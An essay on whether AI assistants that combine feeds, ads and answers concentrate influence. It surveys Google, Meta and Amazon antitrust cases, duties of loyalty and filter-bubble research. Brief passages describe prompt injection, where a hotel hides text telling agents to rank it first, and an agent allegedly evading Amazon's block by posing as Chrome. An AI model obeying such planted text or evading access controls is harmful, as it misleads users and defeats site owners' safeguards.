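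Google could give its own model, Gemini, better search results than it sells to competitors, charge competitors more, or refuse to supply them. OpenAI once asked for a deal to ground its models' answers in Google's search results, and Google declined. Selling results to competitors also spreads Google's ranking into their answers. Google typically passes on only the first ten results, so a page ranked eleventh doesn't reach any assistant that depends on Google.

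Stucke illustrates the advantage with a small test. In October 2025, three assistants reviewed a blog post that mentioned the September assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk. Gemini's answer was accurate, but ChatGPT's and Claude's treated Kirk as still alive. Stucke attributes the difference to Google's index. That seems too strong, since any working search engine would have returned the news, and the other two assistants probably didn't search at all. Assistants also depend less on Google than Stucke's argument implies. Several use Bing or the independent search engine Brave, and OpenAI has built its own index.

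The last barrier is the difficulty of leaving an assistant that remembers its user. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers will lose out if generative AI becomes another duopoly*, compares such an assistant to a human one who knows an executive's favourite restaurants and their partner's birthday. Every conversation adds something a new assistant would have to learn. Phones show how strong this effect can be. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that only 8% of recent iPhone buyers had switched from Android, and 5% had gone the other way. Once leaving is hard, an operator can let the assistant's answers get worse, for instance by adding sponsored suggestions, until users are annoyed enough to start again with another.

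### The cases so far

#### Google Search in the United States

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others billions of dollars a year for exclusive pre-installation. Anita Srinivasan explains in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that the remedies, issued in September 2025, prohibit exclusive default contracts for Google Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. The remedies therefore cover Gemini, a chatbot that had little role in the illegal conduct.

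The order has large gaps, though. Google can still pay to be the default if the contract isn't exclusive and comes up for renewal every year. Qualified competitors get data from Google's index, but Stucke points out that they get only a one-time snapshot. That is of little use for questions about this morning's news. Mehta also declined to make Google sell Chrome or to ban self-preferencing, partly because he thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been for decades.

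Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want to keep the monopoly finding but overturn the permission for Google to share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states say in a brief that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Meanwhile, they are arguing in the lower court about what the existing order requires,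 and Google complains that enforcers want more than the judge intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

The order's main benefit for combined mediation is that a phone maker can offer a rival assistant alongside Gemini. Google still owns its search engine, browser, video service and assistant.

#### Google's advertising technology

The second US case concerns the ads that Google places on other companies' websites. Publishers use an ad server to manage their ad space and an exchange to auction it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully tied its server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. Publishers who wanted full access to Google's pool of advertisers had to use both. Google had also given itself advantages in the auctions, including Last Look, which let it see the winning bid from other exchanges and beat it by a penny.

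The US government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, AdX, and its ad server for publishers, DFP. Judge Brinkema refused in September 2026, calling a break-up "neither realistic nor needed" (Kirkwood, 2026, *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*). Google must instead connect both products to Prebid, an open-source system that offers a publisher's ad space to many exchanges at once, and must let publishers take their data to rival servers. Its tool for advertisers must stop favouring Google's exchange.

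The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and said it was still considering its options. Montoya (2026) is less positive in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. The order lasts six years instead of the fifteen the government requested, and it exempts DV360, the tool that big advertisers use to buy ads in many formats. Google has appealed, and publishers are trying to stop that appeal from delaying their own trial against the company, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

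The European Commission reached much the same view of Google's conduct and fined the company €2.95 billion in *Case AT.40670* (2025). Constantin's *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary position that only selling part of the business would end the conflict of interest. However, the Commission put off any break-up by asking Google to propose a solution first. Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) describes the American ruling as a new obstacle to a break-up. A sale that applied only in Europe would mean splitting up there a system that Google runs as one worldwide.

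Neither case directly affects the ads a person sees in Google Search, on YouTube or in an assistant. Kirkwood mentions one provision that comes closer, a limit on Google's use of data from services such as YouTube when it bids for ad space on other sites. This restricts how Google pools data across services, but only for that purpose. There may also be an indirect benefit, since assistants will have more independent journalism to draw on if publishers keep more of their advertising revenue.

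#### Google under the EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act imposes fixed duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services other businesses need to reach their customers, so the Commission doesn't have to prove each time that a practice harms competition. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but the 2026 orders against Google work through two older services, Android and Search.

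On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival AI services and to share search data (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). AI chatbots qualify for the data, as search engines do. They will receive daily records for five years at cost-based prices, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). As that title suggests, Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries, which rivals lack. This data sharing goes much further than the single snapshot in the American order.

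A week later, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search ranks the company's own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than competitors'. It imposed a fine of €460 million, or 0.13% of turnover. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the finding leaves out AI Overviews, the AI answers that Google puts above its links. The decision therefore requires Google to treat a rival flight site fairly in the list of results, but not in the AI answer above it.

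Of these measures, the July orders should most help a person who wants to use one company's assistant on a phone that runs another company's software. They do little about an operator that runs both a feed and an assistant.

#### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that message people on WhatsApp. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer its customers, but from 15 January 2026 companies whose main product was a general-purpose assistant had to leave. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew ChatGPT and Copilot from the app, while Meta's own assistant stayed. Meta said chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes, and that people could get rival assistants elsewhere.

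Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month and told Meta in February 2026 that it also planned a temporary order. In March, Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year if they paid a fee for each message. Much of the dispute was then about the size of the fee. A chatbot exchanges dozens of messages with people who may pay nothing for it, so a high enough fee would keep rivals out as effectively as a ban.

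This case comes closest to combined mediation because Meta also selects the feeds and ads on Facebook and Instagram. Cheap access would let people consult a competitor in an app they open many times a day, but it would not give that competitor any influence over Meta's feeds.

#### The UK's requirements for Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025. The status allows the CMA to write rules for Google alone, without first proving an abuse. It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of Search, but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed its first conduct requirements, which cover how Google uses publishers' material in AI answers, ranks results, and offers people a choice of search engine.

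The proposal on publishers addresses what Stucke calls a Hobson's choice. Publishers could not keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without giving up ordinary visibility in Search, which most of them depend on. A separate opt-out would give them something to bargain with. It could also leave the answers with fewer sources if the best newspapers opt out and nobody pays them to return.

### What the remedies can and can't do

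A ban on exclusivity removes part of the incumbent's advantage in the bidding example. Google can still pay to be the first choice on a phone, but it can no longer pay to exclude rivals. This helps people who would look for an alternative, but those who never change a setting will notice no difference.

Choice screens are meant for that second group. A new phone shows a list of providers and makes the owner pick one. Android phones in the EU have shown a choice screen for search since 2020, and Google still handles the great majority of searches there, either because people prefer it or because they pick the name they know. Timing is a further problem with assistants, because the owner chooses during the phone's first few minutes, before knowing how any of them behave, and the memory that builds up afterwards makes switching harder.

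Data sharing narrows the gap in search quality. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a shorter version of Stucke's essay, suggests requiring Google to give rival models automatic access to its index on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Frequent updates matter most for news. But people's searches can reveal who they are even after their names are removed. The more records a regulator removes for privacy, the less the remaining data will help a small competitor.

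Interoperability, the ability of a rival's product to connect to a platform and use its functions, matters more as assistants begin to carry out tasks. A rival assistant that can't read the screen, open an app or respond to a wake word can answer questions but can't book a taxi. However, interoperability also gives one more company's software deep access to a person's phone and possibly their messages.

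Buttle's preferred remedy is portable memory, modelled on Open Banking, the rules that let British customers share their account data with new financial services, and on the right to keep a phone number when changing network. Memory is harder to move than a phone number, which means the same thing on every network. Some of an assistant's memory is plain text, such as "allergic to nuts", but some is inference, such as a guess that the user prefers short answers because they are impatient, and a rival may have no use for these guesses. EU data protection law gives people a right to transfer the data they have provided, but regulators read this as excluding what a company infers from it. Transferring the plain text would still be useful, and some assistants already let new users import it.

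Structural separation changes what a company owns, whereas conduct rules need a supervisor for as long as they last (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining divestiture*). Separation is the only one of these remedies that would end the combination, but American courts have been unwilling to order it. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, enforcers have lost all three of their break-up cases against large technology companies. In the third, they tried to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025 when a judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly.

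Brinkema's reasons would also apply to an assistant. According to Montoya, the judge thought that a sale would be too complex, that conduct rules could achieve the same result, and that AI might disrupt the market anyway. Vaheesan objects that the Supreme Court has called divestiture the "most effective" antitrust remedy and has said that hardship to the defendant is no reason to refuse it. Divestiture would probably be harder in practice for AI than for advertising. Google could sell an ad exchange as a business with its own customers, but separating Gemini from Search would mean removing a model from a product that now uses it to write answers.

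### Antitrust and the marketplace of ideas

All these cases are about markets in the ordinary sense. Stucke argues that antitrust law should also protect the "marketplace of ideas", and that it has done so before.

The precedent is *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared their news. Its bylaws barred members from selling news to outsiders and let a member make it much harder for a local competitor to join. The government sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and AP replied that the First Amendment protected it. The Supreme Court ruled against AP. It said the First Amendment assumes that the public benefits from "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources", and so does not protect private companies that restrict that dissemination. AP had to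 stop considering the harm to existing members when a competitor applied to join, but it didn't have to break up or change its reporting.

The AP case is a close parallel to grounding. A new paper needed AP's news, which its established rivals controlled, just as a chatbot company needs search results from a competitor. In both cases the remedy is access, which judges can order without assessing anyone's content. But the AP case concerned an agreement among more than a thousand newspapers, whereas Google decides alone whom to supply. Since *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004, US courts have been very reluctant to make a single company deal with its rivals. The AP precedent therefore supports Stucke's view of the purpose of antitrust law more strongly than it supports a claim against Google.

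Stucke accepts that existing law is too weak and too slow, and wants legislatures to revive two bills introduced in Congress in 2021. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would presume it illegal for a dominant platform to favour its own products or to discriminate between similar business users. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would go further and, on Stucke's reading, prevent Google from owning both the leading search engine and a language model that relies on it for grounding. Neither bill reached a floor vote in either chamber, so Stucke now looks to the states.

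This use of antitrust has its own political risk. Stucke writes that in February 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sent Apple a warning letter over reports that Apple News promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed conservative ones. Once editorial variety counts as a form of competition, an official can object to a company's choice of articles in the name of open markets, and competition law loses much of its advantage over plurality law.

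### Assistant neutrality

Srinivasan starts from what the US search remedies left out. They govern who can be the default, but say nothing about how an assistant builds its answer or whether the sources stay visible. The post proposes a narrow standard called assistant neutrality, with four parts:

- No contract may reserve a phone's button or wake word for one assistant, and users must be able to reassign it easily.
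- An assistant must disclose what it relied on, with links where feasible.
- Assistant providers must be able to buy access to search indexes and important datasets on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- An independent monitor must publish a few figures, such as the share of answers that name their sources.

The legal basis would be Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. In 2013 the FTC closed an investigation into Google's search ranking without imposing a duty of neutrality. Srinivasan argues that the FTC's 2022 policy statement gives the agency more room to act, because it covers coercive or deceptive conduct before a monopoly has formed.

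The proposal is deliberately modest. Manufacturers could still choose a default, and no regulator would decide the order of links or the layout of a page. It would be fairly cheap to adopt and hard to attack as censorship. But "neutrality" overstates what these duties would achieve. An assistant could satisfy all four and still consistently favor one side, as long as it linked to its sources and the user could reassign the button.

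### Several assistants, one set of values?

The main objection to relying on competition law is that authorities usually judge competition by price and quality. A market with five cheap, accurate and popular assistants could do well on both even if they all gave people much the same selection of news and the same moral outlook.

Shared suppliers are one reason to expect this. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared percentage market shares, which runs from near 0 for many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. A market split equally among four assistants scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. If three of them rent the same model, counting by model raises the score to 75² + 25² = 6,250. Some of the remedies could also add to the similarity, because rivals that train their search systems on Google's data will learn what Google's users clicked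 on, and those clicks depended partly on Google's ranking.

Competing firms can also end up offering the same thing without sharing a supplier. The economist Peter Steiner showed this for radio in 1952. Suppose 80 of every 100 listeners want pop and 20 want classical music. Three competing stations will all play pop, because each gets about 27 listeners that way, more than the 20 it would get by playing classical. A single owner of all three would switch one to classical, because its pop stations would only take listeners from each other. If five competing stations all played pop, each would get only 16 listeners, so one would do better with classical. Enough competition therefore brings variety, but a market with three or four big assistants may not have enough. Unlike radio stations, assistants can adapt to each user at almost no cost, so a minority could get what it wants from a mainstream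 product, though only on that operator's terms.

Stucke's further reason for doubt is that companies may compete by offering something harmful. In an experiment in the summer of 2022, a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube from some of the 742 participants for six weeks. Those participants spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and 22% more time on platforms that the extension didn't cover, such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts can therefore expect to lose attention to competitors that don't. Stucke concludes that privacy law has to limit behavioural advertising, which targets ads by tracking what people do, before more competition can help. The evidence comes from social feeds, so it applies to assistants only to the extent that they too earn money from attention.

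Supporters of competition law can reasonably reply that nobody knows in advance which values people want from an assistant, and that open markets let companies try something different. Elon Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered too "woke", and xAI could put it in front of X's large audience. A challenger with other views but no social network would need the access that these remedies provide. Researchers would have to measure how much the values of today's models differ.

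Even so, competition corrects only the faults that users can detect. People can leave an assistant because its price rises or its answers are wrong, but they won't leave over a story it never mentioned or a slant they share. Antitrust law also allows an assistant to handle 90% of a country's questions if it reached that share just because people like it best.

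## The case for an assistant that answers only to its user

An assistant that works only for its user might find the story that another company's assistant left out. It could also read a feed before its user does, remove posts written to provoke, skip the ads and compare one shop's price with ten others. Supporters accept that one AI may end up between a person and almost everything they see, but they think this could free people from platforms, provided the AI serves only its user.

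Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, ask of any intermediary whether it represents one side or goes between two, whose interests it advances, and how far it decides what the two sides can do with each other. A lawyer represents one client and works for that client's benefit. A social network goes between users and advertisers, takes a cut, and sets most of the terms of their dealings. An assistant built by a platform company will probably do the same, which makes it a "platform agent". An "agent advocate" would be more like the lawyer, and might run on the user's own device.

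### Reordering a feed from outside

The idea is older than ChatGPT. Around 2020, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed middleware, independent software that filters or reorders a platform's content as the user chooses. Facebook would still store the posts, but a user could pick a newspaper, a charity or a start-up to rank them.

Apart from custom feeds on the social network Bluesky, middleware has largely stalled. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, blame the platforms' refusal to share records of what users do, which the platforms justify by citing competition and data protection law. Conventional recommenders such as X's depend on these records, so an outside ranker of the same type could not work without them. The legal scholar Daphne Keller identified a separate privacy problem. A feed contains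 posts that people shared only with friends, and those people never agreed to give them to a third company.

A language model needs far less of this data because it can read the posts. Its user might write, "Local news, my friends' photos and new research on arthritis. One post about politics a day at most, and nothing meant to make me angry." The model compares each post with that text. Lazar and colleagues list four parts that such a recommender needs: a statement of preferences that the user can inspect and correct, a record of what the feed has recently shown, a way to find candidate posts, and a model that ranks them. The user can ask why a post appeared and change the statement if the answer doesn't satisfy them. An agent can also collect friends' posts from Bluesky, Threads, LinkedIn and Mastodon into one list, so the user could leave a platform without losing touch with the people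 on it.

Stated wishes also capture preferences that clicks miss, since many people dislike angry posts but still click on them. A ranker trained on clicks learns only revealed preferences. Lazar and colleagues distinguish these from considered preferences, which are the choices people would make with enough information, better options and more self-control.

There is still little evidence that this works. Lazar and colleagues cite a study in which written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorisation, an established method that predicts ratings from patterns across many users. That is encouraging, but large platforms now use stronger systems, and predicting ratings well does not guarantee a feed that people still like after six months. Language models also cost more to run than conventional rankers. Finally, someone has to write the preferences, but few people use the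 controls that feeds already offer, and Lazar and colleagues admit that they have no easy solution.

An assistant that skipped ads would be popular, but ads pay for much of what it reads. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an assistant could make small payments on its user's behalf. It would read an article, judge whether it was worth the price, and provably forget it if it wasn't, so the publisher would lose nothing. No large publisher sells articles this way.

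### A sponsored hotel and a cheaper one

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a room near a conference. Two hotels fit the request, and one pays the assistant's operator a commission of, say, 15%.

| Per night | Sponsored hotel | Cheaper hotel |
|---|---|---|
| What the room is worth to the user | €200 | €190 |
| Price | €180 | €150 |
| User's gain | €20 | €40 |
| Operator's commission | €27 | €0 |

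An assistant could score each hotel as

Score = user's gain + w × commission,

where w is the weight it gives to its operator's income. With w at zero, the cheaper hotel wins by 40 to 20. With w at 1, the sponsored hotel wins by 47 to 40. The choice flips once w exceeds 20/27, or about 0.74, and the user sees a pleasant, accurate description of a good hotel either way. The operator doesn't even need such a formula. It could get the same result by having the assistant search only the booking sites that pay.

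The assistant may also take the sponsored hotel's commission without being disloyal if the operator passes all of it to the user. The room then costs the user €153, the gain rises to €47, and the sponsored hotel becomes the right choice.

An operator that earns its income from commissions will find it hard to keep w at zero. Charging users a subscription instead removes that temptation, but the operator may still own a booking site it wants to promote. People who can't afford the subscription will also get the assistant that hotels pay for.

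The objective can also go wrong before the user types anything, because a developer has already trained the model and an operator has usually given it standing instructions. A loyal assistant needs training and instructions that leave room for the user's aims. It also needs a way to handle conflicting aims, as when a user asks for less outrage in January but clicks on it every night in March. It seems better for the assistant to follow the written request and occasionally ask whether it still holds than to learn from the clicks without telling the user.

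After three years of booking a person's travel, an assistant has a record of what they will pay and when they are desperate, and whoever holds that record can use it against them. Kapoor and colleagues would keep it on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, and give the user a right to move it elsewhere. They also want publicly funded computing power and capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that an operator can't lose access when a supplier changes its strategy. In 2025 they thought that running such an assistant entirely on a personal device would be infeasible for some time, but Lazar and colleagues found it plausible that the best models of mid-2025 would run on consumer devices within two years.

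#### What the law would forbid

A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to put the interests of the person served ahead of one's own or a third party's. Lawyers, trustees and investment advisers owe one. If the hotel assistant's operator owed one, it could not keep the €27 without the user's informed consent. It also could not rank its own booking site first for the revenue, or tell a hotel that this guest would pay up to €200. A small "sponsored" label would not be enough, because the duty covers the recommendation itself as well as how the operator describes it. But the assistant wouldn't always have to choose the cheapest room. If the user lands at midnight and only the sponsored hotel has a night desk, a loyal assistant would recommend that hotel.

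The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued for treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" that owe a duty of loyalty to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that the directors of a company funded by advertising already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and can't also be loyal to users when the two groups' interests conflict. That objection is hard to answer for Meta or Google, but it has less force against a company whose only income is what its users pay.

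A legal duty also can't guarantee that the software does what its operator intends. Kapoor and colleagues call the problem of ensuring an agent's loyalty "far from solved". In a trick called prompt injection, a hotel could hide a sentence in its web page telling AI agents to rank it first, and a model might follow the instruction. The user would then get the wrong hotel even though the operator had taken no money and broken no promise.

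### What happened to earlier software that served users

In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Lazar described "Attention Guardians", agents that filter content for their users, and predicted that the major platforms would restrict them, while open networks such as Mastodon could welcome them. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, looked for precedents in ad blockers, recommender systems, robo-advisors and spam filters. They compared who controlled each one's infrastructure, data and objective.

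Ad blockers show how a technical rule can limit what users' software may do. A web page loads through many separate requests for text, pictures, ads and trackers. Chrome used to let an extension inspect each request and cancel it using whatever logic its author wrote. Under Manifest V3, a redesign that Google announced in 2019 and enforced over the following years, an extension must give Chrome its filtering rules in advance. Chrome then applies the rules itself and limits how many can be active at once. Google didn't ban any ad blocker or forbid blocking any ad.

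Google had respectable reasons for changing Chrome's extension interface. A malicious extension could abuse the powers the old interface gave it, and the new one can be faster. EasyList, the volunteers' main blocking list, had also become bloated, with about 90% of its resource-blocking rules unused in typical browsing. But Google also sells more of the advertising that these extensions block than anyone else. Developers disagree about how much blocking power Chrome users lost. Firefox kept the old interface, and the blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there with the same lists, which is good evidence that any loss on Chrome came from the interface. An assistant that reorders a feed through a browser extension would need similar permissions.

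Payments from advertisers also changed ad blockers. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting "acceptable" ads through by default and charging large advertisers for inclusion. The software still blocked most ads, but its maker now had advertisers as customers.

The decisive change in spam filtering was in the data it needed. In the early 2000s, volunteers ran public lists of abusive senders, and anyone could argue about who belonged on them. Then criminals began sending spam from huge networks of hijacked computers, and the best defence became software trained on quantities of mail that only the largest providers had. Inboxes improved greatly, but a small business whose newsletters disappear often can't find out why, and the main industry forum for delivery standards restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private. People who use assistants might make a similar trade,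 and many would accept losing the means to challenge results in exchange for better ones.

Robo-advisors, which invest clients' savings automatically, are the best test of a duty of loyalty because financial law already imposed fiduciary or best-interest standards on them. Audits from around 2018 to 2020 found that some questionnaire answers had no effect on a client's risk category, and that firms built very different portfolios for the same category. Many firms also earned money from their own funds, or by depositing clients' spare cash at below-market interest. US regulators proposed extending conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it. The duty gave regulators something to enforce, but firms could still favour themselves through default settings.

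Platform recommenders never had an independent period to lose, since the platforms held the data, the software and the objective from the start.

Gamba and colleagues conclude that software keeps serving users where outsiders can observe the information it needs, run it on infrastructure that the platform doesn't control, and formally challenge the rules. Their four cases can't show how often software stops serving users, and in the spam case, better filters may simply have won. Gamba and colleagues concede that their cases don't settle whether cleaner inboxes required central control. Their account of ad blocking is more persuasive because Firefox provides a comparison.

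### Who writes the rules for agents

Agents now have an equivalent of the browser's extension interface. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, defines how an agent connects to outside services such as a calendar, a database or a shop, including what counts as a tool, which data may pass between them and how a user authorises access. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others adopted it within months, and in December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

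Anyone can read the protocol, propose a change and follow the published discussions. The foundation's governing board consists of its top-tier members, which Gamba and colleagues list as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Users' organisations have no formal standing, and people harmed by a decision have no procedure for contesting it. Other standards bodies have made stronger commitments to users. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards, says that protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict.

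Gamba and colleagues want seats for users' representatives, a way to challenge a specification on the ground that it harms users, and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit. They expect little help from regulation, because the EU's AI Act doesn't mention "agentic systems" and the relevant technical standards aren't due until 2027.

They also write that membership tier decides the outcome of proposals. That may be too strong, since the board powers they describe concern budgets, investments and membership, and the board could have less influence on technical details. The licence also lets anyone run their own software on the protocol. Most people are limited more immediately by the company that hosts their agent, which decides which services the agent may connect to.

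### Amazon against Perplexity

An agent can avoid the protocol by using a website as a person would, but the website's owner may object. Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet in 2025. Comet's optional assistant can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots of the page and guide the assistant.

Amazon had refused permission before Comet's release. Amazon says that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours, PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the assistant identifies itself. In October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse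 Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising and upselling.

In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon, but the order never took lasting effect, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. He reasoned that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, because the assistant is a tool and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. He added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using a browser feature. This was the first ruling by a federal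 appeals court on AI agents and that law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The ruling gives agent advocates limited help. It depends on Comet running on the user's own machine, so an agent that contacts Amazon from its operator's data centre could face a different result. The ruling does not require Amazon to admit agents, and the court said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

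Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal because the judges limited their decision to the facts before them.

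Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

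Amazon's security argument deserves more weight than its record in court suggests. An agent in a logged-in account can see addresses and past orders and spend money, and a hidden instruction on a product page might misdirect it. A shop also can't easily tell an agent posing as an ordinary browser from a thief doing the same. The appeals court called Amazon's evidence weak, noting that only one of its expert's examples of cyber risk involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. But this was an early ruling on whether to keep a temporary order, and it didn't find that such agents are safe.

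The contract argument, that customers agreed to Amazon's conditions, is simpler. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a service like Muse better than a tool on the shopper's own computer, which is closer to a friend sent to the shop with a list. Amazon has other reasons to object to such a tool, which bypasses advertised products. It also launched its own AI agents in 2025.

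Both sides agree on more than the lawsuit suggests. Kapoor and colleagues also want agents to carry credentials that show what they are and who is responsible for them. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which gives honest developers a reason to disguise theirs. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents from the pages people use, a form of mandated interoperability. Without such a rule, identification would let each platform decide which assistants its customers may use there.

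### When the loyal assistant is the only one

Suppose an assistant serves only its user, takes no commissions, keeps its memory on the user's phone, and can access any shop or feed. It is still the only thing its user looks at, so the user loses the accidental check that separate services provide. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a platform agent browsing for people would control both what they see and how it is presented. A user-serving assistant would have the same control. Although it is built to serve the user, it can still make mistakes or carry a value slant from training, and assistants built on the same open model would share that slant.

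Lazar and colleagues think the fear of filter bubbles is exaggerated, because people can already confine themselves to one point of view and mostly don't, and because a user can tell an agent to look for variety. This is a fair answer for users who know what they are missing, but it doesn't help with a slant that neither the user nor the developer has noticed.

It is also unclear what loyalty means when a person asks for advice on a question of judgement. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) measures how far a model's answer moves with the user's opinion and how far with the model's own. In one example, Qwen3.8-27B picks REST when it has to choose between REST and GraphQL, two ways for programs to request data. If a user who leans towards GraphQL asks for an argument in its favour, the model writes a good one, but if the same user asks for help deciding, it makes a case for REST. A standard test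 of one-sidedness, which asks a model to argue for each side in turn, would not detect this preference. Models from different companies behaved very differently in the study.

A model that follows its user's leanings will seldom tell them they are wrong, while one that follows its own opinion gives its developer influence over the decision. Loyalty can't simply mean agreement, because a good human adviser sometimes contradicts a client. A duty of loyalty can stop the operator from taking €27 from a hotel, and the user can check the room's price on another site. To check advice about a vote or a medical treatment, the user would need a second adviser who doesn't rely on the first one's interpretation.

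## The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics reply that most people already have at least one other source of information and advice, and usually more, such as a television channel, a colleague or a group chat. They accept that one company can run a feed, an ad system and an assistant, but doubt that this gives it much control over what anyone believes. Some worry more about what governments would do to prevent such control.

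### Filter bubbles, predicted and measured

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser gave a similar warning about the "filter bubble", in which personalising software shows people more of what they already like until each sees a private version of the world. Politicians and journalists took up the phrase long before anyone had much evidence for the effect.

*Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation*, a 2022 review of the research by Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues, found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. It also found that echo chambers, where people mainly meet views they already share, were much less common than the public debate assumed. British studies estimated that 6% to 8% of the public were in partisan online news echo chambers, and those people had largely chosen to be there. Search engines and social media tended to make people's news slightly more varied, because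 they showed stories from outlets that users would not otherwise have visited.

Research on echo chambers is more divided than sceptics sometimes suggest. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, traced much of the disagreement to method. Studies that map who follows or reposts whom on a social network tend to find echo chambers, while surveys of everything a person reads and watches tend not to. Sceptics can fairly prefer the surveys, since someone with a one-sided X feed may also watch the BBC. But this argument fails if the same operator also supplies the rest of the person's news, and usage data would be needed to estimate how many people are in that position.

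Pariser feared that people in a filter bubble would see too much of their own opinions, whereas the worry about a single assistant is that they will see too much of its operator's. A finding that conservatives' feeds contain plenty of liberal posts is reassuring about the first problem but almost irrelevant to the second. The history of the filter bubble idea is still a good reason to distrust confident predictions about assistants made before anyone has measured their effects.

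### Could an assistant widen what people see?

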